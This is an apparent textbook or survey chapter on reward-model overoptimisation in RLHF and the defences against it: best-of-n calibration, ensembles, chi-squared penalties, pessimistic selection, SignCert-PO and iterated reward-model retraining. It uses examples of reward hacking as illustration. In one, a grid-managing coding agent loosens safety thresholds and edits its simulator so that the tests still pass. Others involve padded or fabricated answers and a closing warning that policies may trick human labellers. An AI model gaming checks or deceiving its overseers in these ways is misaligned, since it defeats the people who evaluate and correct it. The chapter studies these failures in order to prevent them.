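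To choose n by its effect on true reward, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a one-time calibration. The developer scores a set of responses with both the reward model and a more trusted judge, then converts the proxy rewards to percentiles u. If Q(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the best n satisfies

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

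The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so increasing n makes responses below that percentile rarer and those above it more common. At the best n, the resulting gains and losses cancel out.

For example, suppose the true reward at percentile u is Q(u) = u − 0.5u¹⁰⁰, which is close to u except near the top, where the reward model increasingly overrates responses. The average true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 100). It is 0.50 at n = 1, peaks at 0.87 when n = 15, and falls to 0.74 at n = 100 and 0.54 at n = 1,000.

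Khalaf and colleagues overgeneralise when they state that, for any bounded true reward, the curve has at most one turning point and a simple numerical search will therefore find the peak. Suppose responses are good if their learned reward is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n picks a good one rises to 93% at n = 6, falls to about 5% at n = 500, and climbs back to 86% at n = 20,000. The curve never has more turning points than the calibration curve Q, so it has at most one whenever Q does. A developer should therefore plot all of Q before trusting the search.

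In their experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 44-million-parameter proxies, the method found the peak whenever overoptimisation occurred. They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, favouring those with higher scores. With the right amount of randomness, it reached the same peak and did not decline at larger n. Where the proxy always conflicted with the gold reward, the best choice was not to optimise at all. The calibration gives a single n for all prompts and has to be repeated if the policy, the reward model or the mix of prompts changes.

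### Putting the learned reward last

When training has several stages, the developer also has to decide when to use the learned reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. They started with supervised training on example responses, then used reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of agent work, and finished with RLHF. They put rewards that are hard to exploit first so that the policy would spend less time optimising an exploitable one.

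The researchers ordered the stages by how easily the policy could exploit each reward. The instruction-following stage came before two agent stages with programmed checks, even though it used a language-model judge. The policy could already follow instructions fairly well, which left little room to exploit the judge, and the researchers saw no serious exploitation.

RLHF raised the model's win rate on difficult chat prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on two of the three search benchmarks from the previous stage hardly changed, and the third fell from 54.0% to 51.4%, which may be due to chance. A short final stage may therefore improve open-ended answers without much loss in other skills. But Chang and colleagues warn that the order of the stages doesn't protect earlier gains, because each stage changes the same weights. They add that some of their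 conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons.

Running RLHF last probably helps less than it sounds. If RLHF runs for 200 steps, the policy optimises the learned reward for 200 steps whether that stage comes first or last. Putting it last reduces the number of steps only compared with a recipe that keeps using the learned reward in later stages. It also means that the policy is at its most capable when it is trained on the most exploitable reward. The clearest advantage is that a developer who finds that RLHF did harm can return to the previous checkpoint without losing any other training.

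### Limiting capability by the right amount

The methods so far assume that a developer can find a safe stopping point by observing quality. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe unless someone limits its capability. Their argument covers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

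One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do this.

They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the best true reward available to a policy that uses no information about the environment or people's preferences. The other is the much lower true reward that results when a capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to those preferences. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. To stay above V, the proxy reward must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

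$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right] \text{ bits}$$

Here v is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The attainability p_att is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. Knowing one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must identify many alternatives.

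If V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome can be reached only one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so getting them all from comparisons would take at least 4 million comparisons. But a reward model built on a pretrained language model may already have learned a lot about human preferences from text, so the bound doesn't translate directly into a number of comparisons.

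The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another, but real reward models generalise. To allow for this, the researchers group outcomes with the same true reward, which makes the bound depend on how attainable a whole group is. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping may not help. This is plausible only for narrow groups. If "the grid runs much as it does today" counts as one group, a capable agent could almost always attain it, and the requirement falls from millions of bits to about 4 bits. The conclusion therefore depends on how finely the true reward distinguishes between outcomes, which nobody knows.

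The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable results is unrelated to what people value, which is doubtful because people often value present conditions, and these are relatively easy to maintain. It further assumes that the agent maximises its objective perfectly, with full knowledge of its environment. Language models trained for a limited time and then frozen don't explicitly do this, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. The researchers also expect that updating the objective as the agent acts would make the task easier. The argument gives good reason not to rely on unlimited optimisation of a fixed reward, but it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

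Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some such proxy, with some positive amount of optimisation, will improve on the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies are not always equally good. The theorem proves only that such a combination exists, so it gives no guarantee for the proxy a developer actually has.

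To get an idea of how much to optimise, suppose the policy is always the ideal one for a KL penalty of strength β, as in the calculation for the robot arm, and let λ = 1/β be the strength of optimisation. As λ rises, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward among the current policy's responses to the same prompt. More optimisation helps while this covariance is positive and does harm once it is negative. Khalaf and colleagues' condition for the best setting of soft best-of-n likewise requires a covariance of zero.

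A developer can check this during training by sampling two responses per prompt from the current policy and having an independent judge score both. The developer then compares the difference in the judge's scores with the difference in proxy reward across prompts. If the two are no longer positively correlated, the policy is probably near its peak. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 620 prompts, for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The check is imperfect because reinforcement learning follows the ideal path only approximately. An average over all prompts can also hide a decline on some of them, so the developer should also calculate the correlation separately for each important kind of prompt.

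## Making the objective cautious where the reward model may be wrong

A budget limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the reward model is reliable on the responses it moves towards. A developer can also change the objective so that the policy gains less from high scores that are likely to be wrong. To do this, the developer needs some sign of which scores are doubtful, such as disagreement between several reward models or a response that the base policy would hardly ever write.

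### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, usually with different random seeds. If k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, with mean m, the usual ways to combine them are

$$\text{mean: } m \qquad\quad \text{worst case: } \min_i r_i \qquad\quad \text{variance penalty: } m - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(r_i - m)^2$$

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. With λ = 0.5, the three rules can each choose a different response:

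| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 0 | **4.0** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | **2.0** | 2.0 |
| C | 3, 3, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | **2.25** |

A has the highest mean score, although one reward model scores it 0. It is the best choice if that model is mistaken, but a bad one if the other two have the same flaw. The variance penalty applies even when the disagreement comes from one model scoring a response higher than the others do. If the third score for B rose from 5 to 8, B's mean would rise to 4 but its penalised score would fall to 0.

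The cautious rules assume that whenever some ensemble members overrate a response, at least one does not. They also need the members' scores to be on a common scale. Without one, a member can score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, and its score will then always be the worst case. Its training comparisons would not correct this offset. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented the problem with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

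Early results with cautious objectives were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, overoptimisation occurred with the mean but not with the worst case or the variance penalty. All three rules ended with up to about 75% more gold reward than single reward models achieved on average. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as strong, which removed much of the improvement.

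Those labels came from a gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and found clearer limits. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy. Yet more than half the time, two from different pretraining runs gave different responses the highest score out of 16.

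Reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In one best-of-n test on summaries, judged by a larger reward model, these ensembles beat the base policy 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85% for single reward models. But even their members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one of these ensembles, the share of answers containing lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

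In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved that averaging removes only the errors that members make independently. If all members share an error b and each also has an independent error with standard deviation s, the mean of k members has a root-mean-square error of √(b² + s²/k). With b = 0.3 and s = 0.6, this falls from 0.67 for one member to 0.40 for five and 0.32 for 25, but never below 0.30. They also prove that the true reward of the optimised policy approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√k. However, the constant in their bound can be enormous when the KL penalty is weak. It can be about 5 billion for scores between −1 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many members are enough.

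Running several reward models also takes computation that could go into one larger model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with three smaller ones combined by a variance penalty. The ensemble did worse for all four policies trained to write summaries, but better for both trained to follow instructions. Researchers have reduced the computing resources ensembles need by fine-tuning only a small set of added weights for each member, but these members share a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles are less varied.

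### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter than a KL penalty

As in the robot arm calculation, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each of the base policy's responses by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. If the reward model overrates a response by 2 points and β is 0.5, the response gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight it should. The weight of an overrated response therefore grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss in true reward as growing this way, but that loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

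Because this ideal policy only reweights the base policy's responses, a developer can estimate its true reward before training. The developer samples responses from the base policy, has an independent judge score them, and averages the judge's scores with weights e^(r/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that similar estimates of the gain in proxy reward usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly when β was small. The estimate misses any flaw too rare to appear in the sample. Training may also not reach the ideal policy. In their experiments, PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained less proxy reward than the maximum possible at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n came close to that maximum.

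A chi-squared penalty changes the weights. The policy that maximises the average proxy reward minus (β/2)χ² has probabilities

$$P(y) = Q(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \mu}{\beta}\right)$$

where Q is the base policy and the threshold μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as under the base policy, while a KL penalty of the same strength allows a factor of up to 22,000.

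*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example where this matters. Suppose the base policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives an excellent response, worth 1, and a worthless one, worth 0, each with probability 0.05%. Everything else it writes is also worthless. The training comparisons happen to include neither rare response, and the reward model scores them the wrong way round. The table shows the resulting policies.

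| β | Worthless rare response, KL | True reward, KL | Worthless rare response, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.6% | 0.49 |

The same β isn't equally strict under both penalties, so it is fairer to compare them at their best settings. A well-chosen KL penalty reaches 0.47 here, which is nearly as good, but setting it slightly too low loses almost all of that. The paper also constructs a harder case in which no KL penalty works well.

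As explained earlier, the chi-squared divergence limits how much optimisation can amplify a reward model's average error, so penalising it limits the damage directly. The penalty also rules out the catastrophic Goodhart policies of Kwa and colleagues. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 10,000, the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* turns the penalty into a small change to DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. The new method replaces DPO's ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the base policy's, and clips extreme values. It guarantees a policy nearly as good as any other that the comparisons cover well. DPO has no such guarantee unless the comparisons cover every policy it might choose. The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model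 and that the policy can represent the ideal solution. The authors know of no way to find the best β from the data.

### How much improvement a chi-squared bound can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a lower limit on the gain in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's responses, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

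$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For best-of-n, everything on the right is easy to calculate except ρ. If the proxy reward is normally distributed and ρ = 0.8, the figures are:

| n | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31 | none |

With ρ = 0.95, the guarantee at n = 64 would be 0.63. A developer can estimate ρ by having people or an independent judge score a sample of the base policy's responses. However, the sample may miss the rare, large errors that lower ρ most.

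Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies with each penalty, using five random seeds and the best strength they tested. For a language model, the median gold reward was 16.4 before training, and after training it was 9.2 without a penalty, 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the chi-squared penalty's practical advantage for chatbots is still uncertain.

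A penalty can compare only the policy's actions with those of the base policy, or it can also compare the situations the two policies reach. These two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that works through many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the individual actions but eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising only differences in actions therefore produced policies no better than the base policy. Also penalising differences in the situations reached removed most of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward.

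Both penalties measure only how much more likely a response has become. They discourage excellent responses that the base policy rarely writes, and do little about small scoring errors on ordinary responses, such as consistently higher scores for longer answers.

### Pessimistic selection instead of best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty without training. Their method draws responses from the base policy and accepts each one with a probability that depends on its score, so that the accepted responses follow the penalised policy. A response that scores below the threshold μ is never accepted. One that scores 3 points above μ is only three times as likely to be accepted as one that scores 1 point above it, whereas best-of-n always chooses the higher-scoring response.

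The earlier reward model gives a score of 5 to one bad response in 10,000, whose true reward is −5. With β = 0.01, the threshold is 1.95 and the pessimistic method needs about 300 draws to accept a response. It returns a bad response 3% of the time, and its average true reward is 2.4. Best-of-n had a slightly higher average at its peak, 2.7 at n = 400, but fell to −1.7 at n = 10,000. The pessimistic method's average stays at 2.4 even when it is allowed more draws.

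Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses to a prompt, and compare the result with a policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base policy is C − 1. For C of at least 16, every method has some case in which it loses at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

in true reward against such a policy. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, this is 0.25, and no amount of computation can avoid it. The pessimistic method matches this limit up to a constant factor if β is well chosen. Best-of-n with an ideal n matches it only when the base policy gives every response of the better policy a reasonable probability, not just most of them.

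In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under the pessimistic method levelled off. The guarantee rules out further decline from drawing more responses, but a badly chosen β can still do harm, so a developer still needs an independent judge to set β.

### Caps, penalties and limits on parts of the reward

A simpler way to be cautious is to stop rewarding very high scores. A cap replaces the score r with min(r, c). Squashing replaces it with

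$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_0)}}$$

where r₀ is the score of a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is the predicted chance that people prefer the response to the reference. Raising the score from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the squashed reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01, so the policy has little reason to chase extreme scores.

Both changes rely on extreme scores carrying little information about quality. When that is true, a cap can work well. In the example with the rare bad response, suppose the developer caps scores at 2 and picks at random among the responses that reach the cap. Only 0.4% of the picks are bad, and the average true reward is 2.3, almost the same as under the pessimistic method. But a cap doesn't correct errors below it. Squashing has no effect on best-of-n with a single reward model, because it doesn't change the order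 of the scores.

A developer who already knows which feature the policy exploits can adjust the reward to counter it. For example, a length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word. The penalty applies whether or not the extra words are padding, so it also discourages long answers that people need. The right size of penalty may also change as the policy learns. A length penalty would have made Eisenstein and colleagues' factual summaries worse, because they were already too short. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, point out that length penalties miss other exploits, such as gaming tests.

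A constraint lets a feature contribute until it stops tracking quality. Suppose a pilot shows that longer answers are better up to an average of 200 words and worse beyond that. Instead of a fixed penalty per word, training uses a penalty λ that changes after each update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{average length} - 200)\bigr)$$

where α sets how quickly the penalty adapts. If answers average 250 words and α is 0.001, λ rises by 0.05 at each update until they shorten. While they average less than 200 words, λ falls back towards zero and length is free to increase. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy could meet it by writing 20 words for half the prompts and 380 for the rest. It also has to come from a pilot with the whole reward in place, since the point where length stops helping may depend on what else the policy is learning.

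Beigi and colleagues use the same kind of adaptive limit for features nobody has written as a formula. They train a new reward model to tell an optimised policy's responses from the base policy's. They then split its score into contributions from many internal features, and flag the features whose contributions are unusually large on known examples of exploitation. They train the policy further on the rest of the score, with a limit on the flagged part. They report that their methods reduced exploitation while keeping other abilities within 3% of the original model's. But the flagging starts from known examples, so an exploit nobody has noticed stays in the reward.

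### Discounting updates whose direction is doubtful

GRPO and similar algorithms make a response more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score minus the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Ono and colleagues argue that errors do the most damage when they give the advantage the wrong sign, because training then reinforces a response it should suppress.

To find doubtful signs, they ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse them. A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers h, then calculates the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If w is the list of weights and h̄ is the group's average h, the advantage is A = w · (h − h̄). A change of size δ in the weights can alter it by at most δ‖h − h̄‖, where ‖h − h̄‖ is the distance between h and h̄. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore

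$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of change to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, one at a distance of 1 from the group's average and the other at a distance of 10. Then Δ is 0.5 for the nearer response and 0.05 for the farther one. With ε = 0.1, the nearer response keeps 80% of its advantage. The farther one's advantage is multiplied by −1, so training makes that response less likely instead of more likely.

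The researchers set ε as a percentile of Δ in each batch, so at the 40th percentile, 40% of the responses have their updates reversed. This is harsher than ignoring doubtful responses, and it would be counterproductive where the reward model was right.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of task and policy. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's response to a human-written one.

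| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 16% | 21% | 6% | 60% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27% | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25% | 64% | 38% | 72% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 38% | 27% | 38% | 49% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 48% | 42% | 47% | 51% |

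SignCert-PO had the highest average in five of the six cases, even counting two defences that the table omits. One of those defences reached 78% on summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The gains were largest where the reward model was weakest, and some of the smaller gains were within the variation between runs. The researchers used the gold model to choose every method's settings, so a developer without one should expect somewhat worse results.

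The method still needs a KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed when the penalty was very weak. It considers changes only to the reward model's final weights, although Δ also predicted fairly well which signs would survive random changes to the whole model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The method mainly fails to correct errors that the reward model makes confidently. If a reward model strongly favours long answers, a padded answer will have a large advantage that no small change to the weights can reverse, and the method will leave most of that advantage in place.

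### Costs and remaining errors

| Method | Extra computation | Improvement it may give up | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several reward models to train and run, plus several pretraining runs for the most varied kind | Good responses on which members disagree | Errors that members share |
| Chi-squared penalty | Little for single answers, but an extra network to estimate the divergence for agents | Good responses that the base policy rarely writes | Errors on ordinary responses |
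| Pessimistic selection | Often hundreds of draws per answer | Some of the gain at best-of-n's peak | Errors on ordinary responses |
| Cap or squashing | Almost none | Differences between the best responses | Errors at moderate scores |
| Length penalty or constraint | A pilot to set the penalty or limit | Answers that need more of the restricted feature | Exploits that nobody has identified |
| SignCert-PO | Almost none: 7.5 seconds per step with or without it in one test | Correct updates from close decisions | Confident errors |

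A developer can combine several of these methods, as Coste and colleagues did with an ensemble and a KL penalty. But some errors produce no sign of uncertainty for any of these methods to use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. If the base policy writes both about equally often and every reward model in an ensemble scores both highly, neither score looks uncertain, and all these methods will reward the fabricated argument as much as the proof. The same is true if the people who labelled the comparisons were taken in by fabricated arguments.

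## Updating the reward model between rounds of training

A cautious objective steers the policy away from responses where the reward model is unreliable. A developer can also have people compare such responses and then retrain the reward model on their choices. This approach, called iterated or online RLHF, repeats a cycle:

1. Optimise the policy against the current reward model, within a budget for that round.
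2. Sample pairs of responses from the new policy.
3. Have people compare the responses in each pair.
4. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons, and start again.

The new comparisons restore coverage because optimisation makes overrated responses more common, so people are more likely to see them. If one in 10,000 of the base policy's responses is a bad one that the reward model overrates, a thousand pairs from that policy will contain 0.2 of these responses on average, while a thousand pairs of best-of-400 responses will contain about 78. People will reject nearly all of them, and the next reward model can learn to score them low.

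The cycle is less good at finding excellent responses that the policy hardly ever writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that sampling from the current policy may never produce them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that addresses this by fitting the reward model optimistically, which means that among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, it favours those under which some policy would score highly. The next policy then tries the responses that might be excellent, and people judge them. This is the opposite of the caution described in the previous section. Optimism suits the rounds that collect data because people can correct a wrong guess in the next round, but the final policy has no later round to correct it.

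### The predicted gain from more rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict how much retraining helps. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d from the base policy, in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k, so the curve gives it a gain of (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

$$R_k(d) = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k$$

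The extra gain from retraining is therefore b·d·ln k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, where a single round peaks, the predictions are:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 7.62 |

Retraining also lets the policy go further. If each of four rounds went to its own peak, the policy would cover a total distance of 10.9 and gain 5.44, whereas a single round of that length would leave it 2.1 below the base policy.

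The formula assumes that a and b are the same in every round, but b may fall as comparisons accumulate, and a may fall as the policy improves and has less left to gain. The formula also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of 0.68 leave the policy 2.72 from where it began. Gao and colleagues based this second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their reinforcement learning runs. It fails if one round undoes part of another, for instance by shortening answers that the previous round padded, or if each round restarts from the base policy.

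The prediction must also fail when the rounds become very short, because it grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance but did not know what that distance was. The earlier ceiling of σ√(2K) for normally distributed gold rewards gives a rough check. For σ = 1 and K = 7.4 nats (a distance of 2.72), the ceiling is 3.84. With these values of a and b, the formula predicts a gain above that ceiling from seven rounds onwards, and it may overestimate the gain well before that.

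### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle for four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO with a weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and varied three choices:

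| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The latest round's, all rounds' together, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward to optimise | The latest reward model, an ensemble of all of them, or a single model with their average weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The base policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights |

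When the policy restarted from the base policy and the reward model was trained on all the comparisons, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. Gold reward also rose, but for most methods the gains became small after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, whichever options the researchers chose.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons worked best, particularly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the base policy. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since by the fourth round this reward model had four times as many comparisons as one trained on the latest round alone. The source of the comparisons also mattered. Beyond about 200 nats, gold reward became negative in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest round's comparisons. Both reward models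 had the same amount of data, so the improvement probably came from better coverage.

Ensembles of old and new reward models gave worse results than pooling the comparisons when the models were small, but came close with 160 million parameters.

Policies that continued from the previous round recovered worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves few distinct responses for reinforcement learning to select from. Runs with blended starting points improved steadily on average, but those that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable option. It discards the previous round's policy training but keeps the comparisons, so the next policy is trained against a better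 reward model.

A developer who discovers an exploit should therefore retrain the reward model and return the policy to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared. The experiment is less informative about how many rounds are worthwhile, because the policy was small, the simulated labeller was correct by definition, and the clearest differences appeared far beyond the KL divergence of about 10 nats at which OpenAI's policies typically peaked. Average scores also did not capture all of the remaining error. In every round, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence.

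### Updates without new human judgments

Collecting comparisons in every round is slow, so some researchers update the reward model without new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old comparisons so that responses the current policy is likely to write count for more, then retrains the reward model. It reports that this method reached a higher final reward than standard PPO, which stopped improving early. However, reweighting cannot show what people think of 2,000-word answers if none of the old comparisons includes one.

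In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step, using the policy's hidden states. These are the numbers the policy computes internally while processing a response. An ordinary reward model receives only the text. Their method, R2M, adds a small module that extracts information from the hidden states and mixes it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The hidden states' share of the mix grows as training proceeds.

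After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as preferred and rejected. It trains the new module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged to save computation. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, because the policy's responses grow more alike and would otherwise score almost the same.

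The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.6% |
| Fixed | 30.2% |
| Trained further on labelled comparisons, then fixed | 32.2% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 26.4% |
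| R2M | 38.2% |

The poor result with noise suggests that the hidden states contain useful information. The policy's responses were 8% shorter than with the fixed reward model, so padding doesn't explain the gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

However, R2M uses the reward model's own scores to choose the preferred response in each pair, so it doesn't replace new human comparisons. If the reward model gives a fabricated argument the top score, the update trains it to favour that argument more strongly. Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M allows larger policy changes without overoptimisation, but the benchmark results come from the end of training and don't show where quality would start to fall.

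### Comparisons from users

A developer can also collect comparisons after release by showing users two responses and asking which they prefer. Users have to read both responses, so a terrible one matters here even though it doesn't during training. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) therefore measure regret as the true reward of the best response minus the average for the two responses shown.

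The method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and tracks how uncertain each weight is. For each prompt, it discards any response that is clearly worse than another, even after allowing for this uncertainty. It then shows the user the pair of remaining responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Either response could still be the best, and the user's choice between them is as informative as possible.

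Li and colleagues prove that total regret over T prompts grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret therefore roughly halves each time the number of prompts quadruples. The bound is also proportional to the square root of a factor that grows quickly with the largest possible difference in reward, from about 9.5 for a difference of 2 to 150 for a difference of 5. The factor grows because nearly everyone chooses a response that is far better, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

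The method was tested on a public preference dataset, fed to the system in 20 parts as if it were arriving from users. It achieved higher rewards and win rates than showing a random pair of responses, the two highest-scoring, or the best and the worst. Live users may choose carelessly, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Collecting data this way also exposes users to less certain responses, so the developer should keep it within the limits of a staged release.

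Selecting the most uncertain pairs for comparison also helped slightly during training. With 6,400 comparisons, the reward model reached 70.4% accuracy this way and 69.0% with random selection.

### Can human feedback keep up?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI argued that reward models will probably remain exploitable even as AI becomes much more capable. One of his examples is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. An adversary trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat it 97% of the time. He accepted that regular human feedback reduces this exploitation, but warned that a policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to trick them.

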